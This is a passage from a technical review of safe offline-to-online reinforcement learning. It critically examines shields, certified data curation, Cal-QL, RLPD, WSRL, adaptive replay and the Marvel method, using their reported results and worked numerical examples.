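Galesloot and colleagues add an explicit safety requirement with a shield, which removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses among the rest. Shields usually need an accurate model of the environment. This one needs the log, a list of unsafe and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. The procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate every transition probability from the log and put an interval around it. The half-width is √(log(2/δ_T)/(2n)), where n is the number of times the action appears in that state and δ_T is each transition's share of the total allowed error δ.
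2. For each action, calculate the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, using the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and assuming the safest possible actions afterwards.
3. Keep the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ.
4. Remove the other actions from the reference policy, share their probability equally among those that remain, and run SPIBB on the result.

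If each cost on the two-setting machine counted as entering an unsafe state, ten uses of B would give a confidence interval with a half-width of about 0.45 at δ = 0.1. A shield with θ = 0.2 would therefore remove B, even if the log happened to contain no costs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the test is safe in the real environment, as defined in the second step. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the policy's total risk, because the calculation assumes that only the safest actions follow and leaves out earlier risk, as Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a risky action has a 10% chance of failure and a safe alternative is always available. A shield with θ = 0.2 would allow the risky action in every state, and a policy that took it ten times in a row would fail about 65% of the time.

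The experiments cover four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each configuration. With small logs, shielded methods did better than unshielded ones on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. In Frozen Lake, shielded policies trained on small logs avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

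It is unclear how much of this success the theorem explains. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the test. If none does, the implementation allows the actions closest to passing, a case the guarantee does not cover. Small logs give wide intervals, so states with no passing action are probably most common where the shield helps most. The threshold in Pacman is θ = 0.01, and getting an interval with a half-width of 0.01 takes about 15,000 observations of one action in one state, even at 90% confidence for that transition alone.

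The shield's intervals describe the environment rather than the behaviour policy, so the shield remains valid whichever states a new policy visits, unless the environment changes. Rebuilding the shield after each round of data collection would add a new chance of error. To keep the total chance of error over ten rounds at 0.1, each round could use δ = 0.01, which makes the machine's intervals about 25% wider for the same amount of data.

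### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify the data instead of the policy. Their method suits an operator who cannot write down a cost function but can judge which of two short clips looks safer. A model trained on these comparisons scores whole trajectories. The operator then labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories as within or over the cost limit, and these labels determine how many high-scoring trajectories the method can keep.

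It starts with the top 15% by score and tests whether the fraction of unsafe trajectories among them is at most α. If they pass, it tries a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure. Behaviour cloning then trains on the last selection that passed. If even the first selection fails, the method declines to certify anything and returns a cautious selection with that warning. The guarantee is:

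Pr[ the method certifies a selection and more than α of it is unsafe ] ≤ δ

Haroon and Fleming use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The top 15% would contain about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories, and the selection would pass only if at most four of those were unsafe.

δ limits the probability that the method issues a false certificate, but this does not make an issued certificate 90% likely to be correct. If the best-scoring trajectories in a log were always too unsafe, the method would issue no certificate at least 90% of the time, but every certificate it did issue would be false.

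The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks. The method issued certificates on only four tasks, so eight of the 12 successes had none. Haroon and Fleming report that CDT exceeded the limit on all eight Goal and Button tasks, even when its target was a fifth of the limit, but became safe when they retrained it on a certified selection, though only two of those eight tasks have a certificate. The labels came from the simulator's cost function, so the experiments do not show how human labeling mistakes would affect the results.

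Haroon and Fleming state that the guarantee does not cover the policy's cost. A selection of lucky episodes, like the one in the earlier BC-Safe example, would qualify for a certificate even though the policy cloned from it exceeds the limit.

The certificate also applies only to a selection from one fixed collection of trajectories. Suppose a certified selection has 1,000 trajectories, 200 of them unsafe. If the new policy then adds 500 trajectories and half are unsafe, the unsafe fraction rises from 20% to 30%, above the permitted 25%. Certifying the larger dataset would require labeling a new random sample that includes trajectories from the new policy.

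## Fine-tuning experiments without safety constraints

An offline policy often gets worse when it starts to learn from its own episodes, even in the environment where its training data was collected. Most research on this problem uses tasks with a reward and no cost limit, usually from D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated walking, maze navigation, a robot hand and a robot arm in a kitchen.

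### Why performance drops

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) attributes the drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning to value estimates that are too low. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the pessimistic offline algorithm CQL reached about half of the maximum score offline. It lost this performance when fine-tuning began, and recovered only as the critic's estimates rose to the correct scale.

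Suppose the policy's usual action in some state has a true value of 100, but the critic estimates it at 40. While exploring, the policy tries a worse action with a true value of 60. The new data gives the critic a correct estimate for that action, so the next update shifts the policy towards it. The policy returns to the better action only after the critic corrects its estimate of 40.

Value estimates that are too high can also cause performance to drop. In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023) trained policies on eight walking datasets with TD3+BC, then continued training online with TD3, which lacks TD3+BC's imitation term. On some datasets, performance collapsed almost immediately. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the critic overestimating the value of states it had not seen. The collapse was worse when the data came from a single fixed policy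 than when it came from one that was still learning, which produces more varied data. Keeping the imitation term prevented the collapse but slowed improvement.

Performance can drop further when fine-tuning discards the offline data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several offline policies on a kitchen task using only new data. The success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Zhou and colleagues call a drop "unlearning" if the policy may still recover, and "forgetting" if it has lost so much that recovery is nearly impossible.

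Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a "downward spiral" in the critic's value estimates. The critic's update relies on the estimated value of the next action. In the first online episodes, that action is often one that the log rarely contains, and pessimistic training has given such actions very low values. The update spreads these low values to the states in the new data. If CQL is still running, it lowers the values of untried actions further.

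In the fine-tuning experiments, the critic's error stayed small on new data but grew rapidly on the old log. An engineer who checked the critic only on recent episodes could easily miss this, because training would seem to be going well.

### Cal-QL, RLPD and WSRL

Three methods now serve as common comparisons, and each deals with the start of online learning differently.

Cal-QL changes the offline training. CQL adds the following penalty to the critic's loss:

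α · (average Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average Q(s, a) over logged actions)

Minimising this lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of logged actions. Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in the first average with max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)), where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy. In practice this is the behaviour policy, and the rewards recorded after each state supply the estimate. Once Q(s, a) is below V_ref(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the loss. The aim is a calibrated critic, which means that

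average Q(s, a) over the policy's actions ≥ V_ref(s) for every state in the log.

If the behaviour policy earned 70 from the state in the earlier example, a calibrated critic would estimate at least 70 for the learned policy. The action worth 60 would then no longer look better, but an action worth 80 still might.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 tasks. Its average score rose from 44 before fine-tuning to 90 afterwards, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71 and IQL's from 50 to 69. They also measured cumulative regret, the reward lost during fine-tuning, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Cal-QL averaged 0.22, IQL 0.38 and CQL 0.41. Methods with the same final score can differ in regret. On a door-opening task, CQL and IQL both finished at 88, but CQL had a regret of 0.36 and IQL 0.25.

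Calibration helped most with narrow logs. When a maze log contained only one scripted route, CQL's performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not. With a varied log of the same maze, the two performed similarly.

RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data) skips offline training altogether. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, start with a randomly initialised policy and critics, then use the log during online learning. RLPD has three main components:

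- Half of every training batch comes from the log and half from new episodes.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each critic network, keeps Q(s, a) below a bound set by the size of the network's final weights. The critic therefore cannot assign extreme values to unfamiliar actions, but the policy remains free to try them.
- An ensemble of ten critics allows several updates per environment step without overfitting.

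Across 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method for each group of tasks, and on the door task it scored 2.5 times as high. Ball and colleagues also tested it on the hand tasks with only the 22 human demonstrations from a log of 500 trajectories. RLPD still learned, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of these tasks. The exact share of logged data mattered less, and using half gave the best compromise between speed, final performance and variation between runs.

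WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning), from Zhou and colleagues, does the reverse of RLPD. It keeps the offline policy and critic and discards the log:

1. Train a policy and critic offline, usually with Cal-QL.
2. Run the frozen policy for 5,000 steps to collect warm-up data.
3. Train on the warm-up data and later episodes with soft actor-critic, without any pessimism or imitation. Like RLPD, WSRL uses ten critics and layer normalisation, with four updates per step.

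The warm-up data lets the critic learn what the offline policy achieves before that policy changes. Without warm-up, WSRL did worse or varied much more between runs in three environments. Replacing the warm-up data with the same number of logged transitions was also less effective. Even with warm-up, performance dropped at first, but it recovered quickly.

Zhou and colleagues report that WSRL learns faster than RLPD. In a test with a real robot arm, WSRL improved from inserting a peg in 13 of 20 trials to all 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A robot-learning system based on RLPD, given the same log, had no successes after 50 minutes. However, RLPD does much better on some other tasks.

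### Three regimes

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, explain such reversals by comparing the offline policy with the log it came from. Let J(π₀) be the average reward of the offline policy and J(D) the average reward of the logged trajectories. The reference level is the better of the two:

J_off = max(J(π₀), J(D))

If fine-tuning produces policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N, then:

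stability = minₙ J(πₙ) − J_off

plasticity = maxₙ J(πₙ) − minₙ J(πₙ)

Stability is zero if performance never falls below the reference level, and negative otherwise. Plasticity is the gap between the best and worst performance. Together they give:

best performance = J_off + stability + plasticity

Suppose the log averages 0.10 and the offline policy scores 0.25. During fine-tuning, the score falls to 0.05 and then rises to 0.90. The reference level is 0.25, stability is −0.20 and plasticity is 0.85, and the three add up to 0.90.

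This equation is true by definition, so no experiment could contradict it. It also makes plasticity a poor measure of quality by itself. A policy that rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.90 has a plasticity of only 0.65, because it never fell to 0.05.

Stability can be negative even if fine-tuning causes no drop. One of the door-opening policies never succeeds, although every trajectory in its log does, so its stability is −1 before the first online step.

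The testable claim concerns which source of knowledge to preserve. Li and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- Superior: the offline policy is better than the log, so methods that preserve the policy should do best.
- Inferior: the log is better than the policy, so methods that keep training on the log should do best.
- Comparable: they are about equally good, so it should make little difference which one a method preserves.

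### Testing the prediction

Li and colleagues used 21 combinations of task and dataset from D4RL. They trained offline policies on each with Cal-QL, ReBRAC and behaviour cloning, which gave 63 settings, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds. They assigned each setting to a regime by testing statistically whether J(π₀) and J(D) differed by more than 0.05 on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance.

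Li and colleagues then trained each offline policy online for 500,000 steps in six ways. The baseline was a plain warm start. Of the two policy-centred variants, one added 5,000 warm-up steps and the other added the penalties from offline training. The two log-centred variants drew half of each batch from the logged data, and one of them also reset the networks to random values, as in RLPD. A mixed variant used both the logged data and the offline penalties. Within each setting, they compared the better policy-centred variant with the better log-centred one.

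| Result after fine-tuning | Superior (32 settings) | Comparable (8) | Inferior (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-centred variant better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No significant difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Log-centred variant better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The prediction was correct in 45 of 63 settings (71%). The result was the opposite of the prediction in three settings, and the other 15 were partial mismatches, such as a tie where the framework predicted a winner. Always predicting a win for the policy-centred variant would have been correct in only 27 settings, so the regimes help predict the result. But the 63 settings are not independent, because each dataset appears three times.

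The prediction of a tie is the weakest part. It held in only two of the eight comparable settings, though Li and colleagues note that the average difference was below 0.1 in six of the eight. If the margin is widened from 0.05 to 0.1, 23 settings count as comparable, but only five of those are ties, and the total number of correct predictions falls to 37. Removing the margin gives 46 correct predictions and five opposite results.

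Li and colleagues also tried classifying the settings by other measures. When they used the critic's estimated values instead of actual rewards, 51% of the predictions were correct and 30% were opposite. On a physical system, an engineer can calculate a log's average reward from the log itself, but needs evaluation rollouts to measure the offline policy's reward. An engineer who used the critic's estimates to avoid those rollouts would often choose the wrong kind of method.

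### Why one baseline can mislead

The regimes help explain when RLPD or WSRL does better. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, all 36 logged trajectories succeed, but the Cal-QL policy succeeds only 1% of the time. WSRL discards the logged trajectories and collects 5,000 warm-up steps, almost all of them from failures. Because the task rewards only success, these steps give little indication of what to do. RLPD draws half of every batch from the successful trajectories and does much better.

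WSRL does much better than RLPD in a large maze, where about 10% of the logged trajectories reach the goal and the Cal-QL policy reaches it 25% of the time. WSRL can build on that policy, whereas RLPD has to learn again from a log of mostly failures.

The critic's behaviour fits this explanation. In an example from the inferior regime, training with warm-up but without the log raised the critic's squared error on logged data above 1,000, and the value estimates diverged. In an example from the superior regime, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge.

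A new method that starts from a good offline policy could therefore beat RLPD in the maze just because offline training is useful there. Comparing it with WSRL as well would show whether the new method adds anything more. The earlier results from Nakamoto and colleagues show a similar reversal. Hy-Q, the hybrid algorithm described in the section on theory, scored 99 on the ball task, the highest of the nine methods with results on that task, but scored 0 in both large mazes.

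The regime depends on the offline training method as well as the task. In one kitchen dataset, the logged trajectories score 0.59 on average. A policy trained on this dataset with Cal-QL scores 0.76, which is the superior regime, while one trained with ReBRAC scores only 0.13, which is the inferior regime. A baseline that suits one offline method may therefore be too easy to beat with another.

The 63-setting experiment tests components of RLPD and WSRL rather than the full methods. All its variants make one update per step, while WSRL makes four and RLPD often makes more. The 71% figure is evidence about what to preserve, but it does not measure how often the full WSRL would beat RLPD.

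### Early drops and late gains

Li and colleagues mostly chose the winner based on the last 50,000 of the 500,000 steps, so a method that collapsed early and then recovered could win. They report early results separately, which lead to different choices. The table gives averages for the superior regime, where improvement is the best performance minus the reference level.

| Variant | Stability after 50,000 steps | Improvement after 50,000 | Improvement after 500,000 |
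|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warm start | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Offline penalties | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Log | −0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Log and reset | −0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| Log and offline penalties | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Warm-up gives the largest final gain, but the policy's performance drops by a third of the scale during fine-tuning. Combining the log with offline penalties almost eliminates the drop but gives the smallest final gain. This mixed variant was not eligible to win any of the 63 comparisons, although it would be an obvious candidate if a temporary drop were dangerous. Resetting the networks causes the largest drop, but final performance is still nearly as good as with the plain warm start.

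The same table for the inferior regime favours resetting after 500,000 steps, with an average improvement of 0.10, compared with −0.18 for warm-up. After 50,000 steps, every variant is still far below the reference level, and the mixed variant is the closest to it. (Some of the stability scores for the inferior and comparable regimes are better after 500,000 steps than after 50,000. That is impossible for the same runs, because the lowest score so far can only fall, so those averages need caution.)

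### How to fill the replay buffer

Besides keeping or discarding the log, the two options compared above, an engineer can adjust how much of each training batch comes from it. Online algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it. If the buffer holds one million logged transitions and 10,000 new ones, uniform sampling makes new data only about 1% of each batch. Ball and colleagues found that filling the buffer with a large log of mediocre data helped at first but limited later improvement. Drawing half of each batch from the log and half from new data avoided this.

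Song, Lee and Park (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the proportion change during training. Their method, ARB, favours trajectories that resemble the current policy's behaviour. For a trajectory of T steps, every transition receives the weight

w = exp( (1/T) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) / λ ),

up to a constant factor. ARB also clips very high and very low log-probabilities. A smaller λ makes the preference stronger. If one trajectory's average log-probability is 1 lower than another's, its transitions receive about 14% of the other's weight with λ = 0.5, and 82% with λ = 5. ARB recalculates the weights every 1,000 steps, so old data gradually loses influence as the policy moves away from it.

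Song and colleagues compared ARB with four alternatives. Uniform sampling loads the whole log, the fixed-half strategy follows RLPD, and the best-only strategy keeps the 50,000 logged transitions from the highest-reward trajectories. Balanced replay trains another model to estimate which transitions are most like new data. The scores are averages over Cal-QL and two IQL-based methods, with one million online steps and four seeds.

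| Log | Uniform | Fixed half | Best only | Balanced replay | ARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, random policy | 18.8 | 22.6 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Walking, policy still learning | 75.4 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 86.6 |
| Walking, medium policy | 70.3 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 86.7 |
| Walking, medium and expert | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| Mazes | 78.6 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 88.2 |

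ARB has the highest average in every row, and its lead is largest on the log from a random policy. The best-only strategy is the strongest alternative on one type of log and the weakest on three others. This suggests a log's value does not depend only on its successful trajectories. In the mazes, a learner can combine parts of several failed attempts.

ARB's average advantage over the alternatives does not hold in every case. With Cal-QL, the best-only strategy scores slightly higher than ARB on the last two types of walking log. ARB also needs tuning. Song and colleagues use λ = 5 for Cal-QL and 0.5 for the other two methods, and in one maze, raising the upper clipping bound from 7 to 12 reduced the score from 82 to about 30.

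A preference for familiar behaviour could cause a problem if the log also records costs. Suppose a policy for the two-setting machine uses B in 1% of steps. With λ = 0.5, a logged trajectory that uses B throughout would get about one ten-thousandth of the weight of a trajectory that uses only A. A cost critic trained on this buffer would almost never be trained on data showing that B is dangerous. With λ = 5, the B trajectory would get about 0.4 times the weight of the A trajectory. Song and colleagues did not study costs, so it is unclear how often this would matter.

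### Scoring by the amount of data seen

Comparisons at the end of training also hide how much data a method needed to get there. Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, propose plotting performance against the amount of data available to the learner, in a single curve that covers both phases:

1. Start with 5,000 logged transitions in the replay buffer.
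2. Add the rest of the log gradually. In the main experiments, the learner makes one update for each new transition.
3. Evaluate the policy at regular intervals.
4. When the log runs out, let the policy collect new transitions and continue the same curve.

Sujit and colleagues found that most of the offline algorithms they tested on the walking tasks reached about 90% of their final performance with half of the log, and many stopped improving after 20–30% of it. They conclude that the algorithms use data efficiently, but also that the benchmarks may be too easy. The 500,000 steps of online training that followed usually improved performance only modestly, except when the log came from a random policy.

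The gradual approach can also test how a method responds to changes in data quality. Sujit and colleagues took the first third of the learners' data from a random policy, the second from a medium policy and the last from an expert. CQL scored 93 and 110 on two of the simulated robots but less than 1 on the third. TD3+BC scored 112 on that third robot but only 8 on one of the others. Testing on a single robot could therefore have made either method look more adaptable.

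Plotting performance against the amount of data used makes it easier to compare methods that learn mostly from logged data with methods that learn mostly online. But the plot counts logged and new transitions equally, although on a physical system only new ones require running the machine. The horizontal axis also leaves out evaluation rollouts. Sujit and colleagues suggest off-policy evaluation where rollouts are impractical, and demonstrate it with FQE. A misleading value estimate could then distort the whole curve.

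### Lost reward and harm

All of these experiments measure only reward, so a temporary drop in it counts as inefficiency, not harm. A learner can have no regret and still exceed a cost limit, as the two-setting machine shows. Without the limit, the best policy always uses B and earns 200 per episode. A learner that always uses B therefore has no regret, but it incurs a cost of 20 per episode, four times the limit. Switching temporarily to A loses 100 in reward per episode but incurs no cost.

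The three comparison methods would also create different risks at the start of fine-tuning. A randomly initialised RLPD policy would probably use B in about half the steps, for an expected cost of 10 per episode. WSRL keeps the offline policy frozen for 5,000 warm-up steps, or 50 episodes on this machine. If that policy always used B, warm-up would incur a total cost of about 1,000 before the first correction. If it were safe, warm-up would be the safest part of fine-tuning, because the policy does not change. Cal-QL avoids a long frozen phase, but its calibration applies to reward, not to whether the estimated cost is on the correct side of the limit.

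Nakamoto and colleagues mention danger as a reason to avoid methods that begin with poor policies, but their regret score would not distinguish a robot that stands still from one that falls over if both received no reward. The stability score from Li and colleagues comes closer to a safety measure because it records the worst performance instead of the average, but they evaluate the policy only every 5,000 steps, so the score could miss a shorter drop. Measuring harm would require adding up the cost of every training episode, and this total becomes essential when researchers adapt these methods to cost limits.

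## Fine-tuning experiments with safety constraints

A warm start under a cost limit uses a cost critic as well as a reward critic from offline training, and it also needs a starting value for the Lagrange multiplier. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that the offline critics and the multiplier's starting value can both hinder online learning, and they built a method called Marvel to correct them.

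The clearest example is BallCircle, a BulletSafetyGym task run with a cost limit of 20. A policy trained offline with CPQ earned a reward of 166.0 at a cost of 11.0. After 100 online updates from a plain warm start, its reward had fallen to 54.7 and its cost to zero. After 500 updates, it earned 176.6, while a learner that started from scratch reached 241.7. Both ended within the cost limit, so offline training made the online learner worse in this task.

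### What a warm start inherits

CPQ's cost critic overstates the cost of out-of-distribution actions. It also gives familiar actions values close to zero, because most logged steps in these tasks incur no cost. The policy therefore keeps to familiar actions even when its cost is far below the limit, so it collects no data that could correct the critic. The same happens to a learner that never uses setting B on the two-setting machine.

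The multiplier λ causes a different problem because, offline, it keeps rising as long as the estimated cost is above the limit, even if the estimate is wrong. BEAR-Lag finished offline training on BallCircle with a multiplier of about 1,500, while the online algorithm, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC-Lag), needed only about 0.65. On the two-setting machine, where the correct multiplier is 5, a value of 1,500 would penalize each use of B by 300, against an extra reward of 1. Starting λ at zero has the opposite risk, because the policy ignores cost until λ has grown. CPQ has no cost multiplier to carry over.

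### Correcting the critics with the old log

Marvel's first component, value pre-alignment, runs after offline training and before the first online episode. It holds the offline policy π₀ fixed and trains both critics on the log again, this time without the offline penalties:

Qr(s, a) ← r + γ [Qr(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′ | s′)]

Qc(s, a) ← c + γ [Qc(s′, a′) − αc log π₀(a′ | s′)]

Here a′ is an action that π₀ would take in s′. Without the logarithms, this is fitted Q evaluation. The logarithms raise the estimated reward and cost of states where π₀ spreads its probability over many actions. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.001 and αc to 0.0005, so the term encourages exploration more than it discourages it. It changes the estimated discounted cost only slightly, by about 0.25 when γ = 0.99 and the average log-probability has size 5.

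They also prove a bound on the error that remains after K rounds:

‖Q_K − Q\*‖ ≤ √(C ε) / (1 − γ) + γᴷ ‖Q₀ − Q\*‖

Q₀ is the critic from offline training, Q\* is the exact solution of the update, C is the coverage coefficient of π₀, and ε is the error of one round of regression, which shrinks as the log grows. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the influence of the offline critic to 1%. More rounds do not reduce the other term. If √ε is 0.01 and C is 100, that term is 10, while the discounted cost is at most 100.

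The bound also assumes that the log covers whatever π₀ does. If the ten logged uses of B happened to incur no cost, pre-alignment would estimate B's cost as roughly zero. It would also remove CPQ's penalty, which might have kept the policy away from B. The learner would then have to incur B's true cost to correct the estimate.

Chen and colleagues checked the critics by comparing how the critics ranked state–action pairs with the ranking from simulated episodes. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly, and −1 that they are reversed. For cost in BallCircle, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.83 on logged pairs and from −0.25 to 0.36 on random pairs. In CarRun, it rose from −0.43 to 0.49 on logged pairs but only from −0.24 to 0.13 on random ones. The cost critic therefore remained weaker on unfamiliar actions, which are the ones an agent tries when it explores.

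Cost estimates can be ranked well even if they are all too low. This does not distort Marvel's multiplier, which depends on the measured cost of online episodes.

The reward critic needed correction more than the cost critic did. In BallCircle, without the logarithms, pre-aligning both critics gave a final reward of 511.3, pre-aligning only the reward critic gave 364.7, and pre-aligning only the cost critic gave 64.1. This fits CPQ's design, which counts no future reward after an action that looks unsafe and so distorts the reward critic too. With the logarithms, pre-aligning both critics gave a final reward of 603.9.

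When Chen and colleagues replaced the offline critics with untrained ones before pre-alignment, the final policy had a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0. According to the bound, the starting critic should stop mattering after enough rounds. The failure suggests that their pre-alignment was too short, so some of the offline distortion probably remains in Marvel as well.

### A controller for the multiplier

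Marvel's second component adapts the controller from Stooke and colleagues. After each batch of episodes with measured cost c_t and limit d, it computes:

e_t = c_t − d

I_t = max(0, I_{t−1} + Kᵢ e_t)

λ_t = max(0, Kₚ ē_t + I_t + K_d D_t)

Here ē_t is a smoothed version of the excess e_t, and D_t is the recent rise in smoothed cost, or zero if cost has fallen. Using I_t alone would give the ordinary multiplier update. The other two terms let λ respond to the latest excess and to rising cost.

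The gains Kₚ, Kᵢ and K_d set how strongly λ responds, and they change during training too. With c̄ as the average of recent smoothed costs, Kₚ and Kᵢ follow

K ← K · (1 + 0.05 (c̄ − d) / c̄),

and K_d grows when costs vary a lot. Every gain stays between 0.1 and 10 times its starting value. In the experiments, swapping this adaptive version for fixed gains made the cost swing widely and often exceed the limit, even where its average was close to 20.

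The rule lowers the gains much faster than it raises them. Kₚ and Kᵢ can grow by at most 5% per update, however high the cost. But if the average cost is 1 and the limit is 20, the rule calls for a 95% cut in a single update, which takes them down to their floor. After a very safe period, the controller therefore responds at a tenth of its starting strength and needs at least 47 updates to recover. An offline policy with almost no cost would weaken the controller in this way just as exploration begins.

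It is also unclear how to reproduce the results from the listed settings. BallCircle needs a λ of 0.65, and Chen and colleagues report near-optimal performance there within 20 updates. But with the published starting gains, a steady excess of 70 and one controller update per policy update, λ would still be below 0.04 after 20 updates. Their pseudocode places the controller in an inner loop, so it may run more than once per plotted update.

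### Marvel's results

The experiments cover ten DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 20 and five random seeds. Chen and colleagues added random behaviour to the DSRL logs to vary their quality, trained offline with CPQ and continued online with SAC-Lag. Each update follows three new episodes, so 500 updates use 1,500 episodes.

The baselines for Marvel are a plain warm start, SAC-Lag trained from scratch, and three methods designed only to maximize reward. SO2 updates the critics more often and adds noise to the actions in their targets. JSRL (jump-start reinforcement learning) first runs the offline policy and then switches to a new one. PEX (policy expansion) keeps the offline policy alongside a new one and uses the critic's estimates to choose between their actions. The table gives final reward and cost after 500 updates, or 4,000 for AntCircle and HalfCheetah.

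| Task | Offline policy | Marvel | From scratch | Warm start | SO2 | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 603.9 / 19.8 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 58.4 / 2.0 | −4.3 / 39.9 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 306.6 / 5.5 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 286.8 / 12.1 | −555.6 / 88.8 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 341.3 / 19.5 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 115.9 / 9.1 | −12.6 / 142.9 |
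| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 547.5 / 18.2 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 522.2 / 16.2 | 153.0 / 38.8 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 3.7 / 1.3 | 6.9 / 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1544.8 / 20.0 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 559.4 / 23.9 | −155.6 / 0.2 |

Marvel has the highest reward of any policy within the cost limit on four of these six tasks. Its CarRun result is especially useful because fine-tuning cut the cost from 72.0 to 18.2 without losing reward. In BallRun, training from scratch ends slightly ahead. PEX does best in AntCircle, but none of these methods really learned that task. CDT reached a reward of 221.6 there offline, although its cost of 54.7 was far over the limit.

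The other four tasks appear only as learning curves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in one of them, AntRun, fine-tuning brought no significant improvement.

They also write that Marvel's cost stays below the limit in every environment, which is slightly too strong. When Marvel started from a better offline policy in BallCircle, its cost ended at 20.9, above the limit. In BallCircle, CarCircle and HalfCheetah, the average costs in the table are within 0.5 of the limit, so some of the five training runs probably finished above it.

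Comparing fine-tuning with only one weak offline policy can exaggerate its value, as the CDT results show. Trained only on logged data, CDT earned a reward of 521.7 in BallCircle at a cost of 18.3, and 328.7 in CarCircle at a cost of 18.1. Marvel needed 1,500 new episodes to get from CPQ's results to rewards of 603.9 and 341.3. In CarCircle, a better offline method alone would have given a user almost all of that improvement. In HalfCheetah, a fine-tuned CDT reached 1536.7 at a cost of 3.9, nearly Marvel's reward at a fifth of its cost. CDT does not replace Marvel, however, because it exceeded the cost limit on BallRun, CarRun and AntCircle, both before and after fine-tuning.

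### How strong the baselines were

According to the main text, all the baselines used Marvel's adaptive controller, but according to the appendix, the warm start did not. The discrepancy probably makes little difference, because an ablation with the controller but no pre-alignment performed much like the warm start.

Sharing the controller helps isolate the effect of pre-alignment, but it may not suit some baselines. In JSRL and PEX, two policies produce each episode, while λ affects only the training of the new one. If the safe offline policy acts for most of an episode, the measured cost is low and λ falls, even though the new policy may still be dangerous. JSRL ended BallCircle with a reward of 1.6 and a cost of 165.4, while its guide had a cost of only 11.0 and the learner from scratch reached 10.9 with the same number of updates. Because JSRL did so much worse than either of these alone,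 its result provides little evidence about the merits of guided learning.

On four tasks, Chen and colleagues also compared Marvel with Cal-QL and a version of SAC-Lag that had the log in its replay buffer. They describe Cal-QL's performance as reasonable but below Marvel's, while SAC-Lag with the log went far over the cost limit. This version of SAC-Lag does not test RLPD, because it loads the log but leaves out RLPD's three main components. Chen and colleagues also did not test WSRL, which corrects the critics with new episodes instead of the old log. Testing WSRL with a cost critic would show whether pre-alignment can replace the warm-up phase, and how much cost that would save.

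Tuning may also have favoured Marvel. Chen and colleagues found that controller gains from a standard library worked much worse in their set-up than their own gains. They used the same gains for every task, which limits this advantage. However, their advice for choosing α and αc relies partly on evaluating the offline policy, and those evaluation episodes should be counted in the interaction budget.

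### Cost on the way to a safe policy

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Marvel can cause cost to spike at the start of fine-tuning, before the controller brings it down. In CarRun, with BEAR-Lag as the offline method, the policy's cost started at 17.0, reached 60.0 after 100 updates and ended at 19.2. At a cost of 60 per episode, ten updates (30 episodes) would add up to 1,800, three times what the limit allows. The curves omit the starting point, and the table begins at 100 updates, after Marvel has already run 300 episodes.

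Learning from scratch can be much less safe during training. In BallRun, its cost after 100 updates was 75.4, compared with 5.8 for Marvel, although it finished slightly ahead. The logged data made training safer in this task, though it would seem to have contributed nothing if only the final policy mattered.

An additional plot shows the highest reward so far against the total cost incurred since training began. Marvel has the best curve, which supports the claim that it learns more for each unit of harm. But Chen and colleagues' definition of the highest reward doesn't require the policy to meet the cost limit. In BallRun, the learner trained from scratch earned a reward of 1055.9 after 100 updates while incurring almost four times the cost limit, and by this measure it would keep that score for the rest of training. Plotting the highest reward among policies that met the limit would fix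 this.

### Keeping the offline policy as a guide

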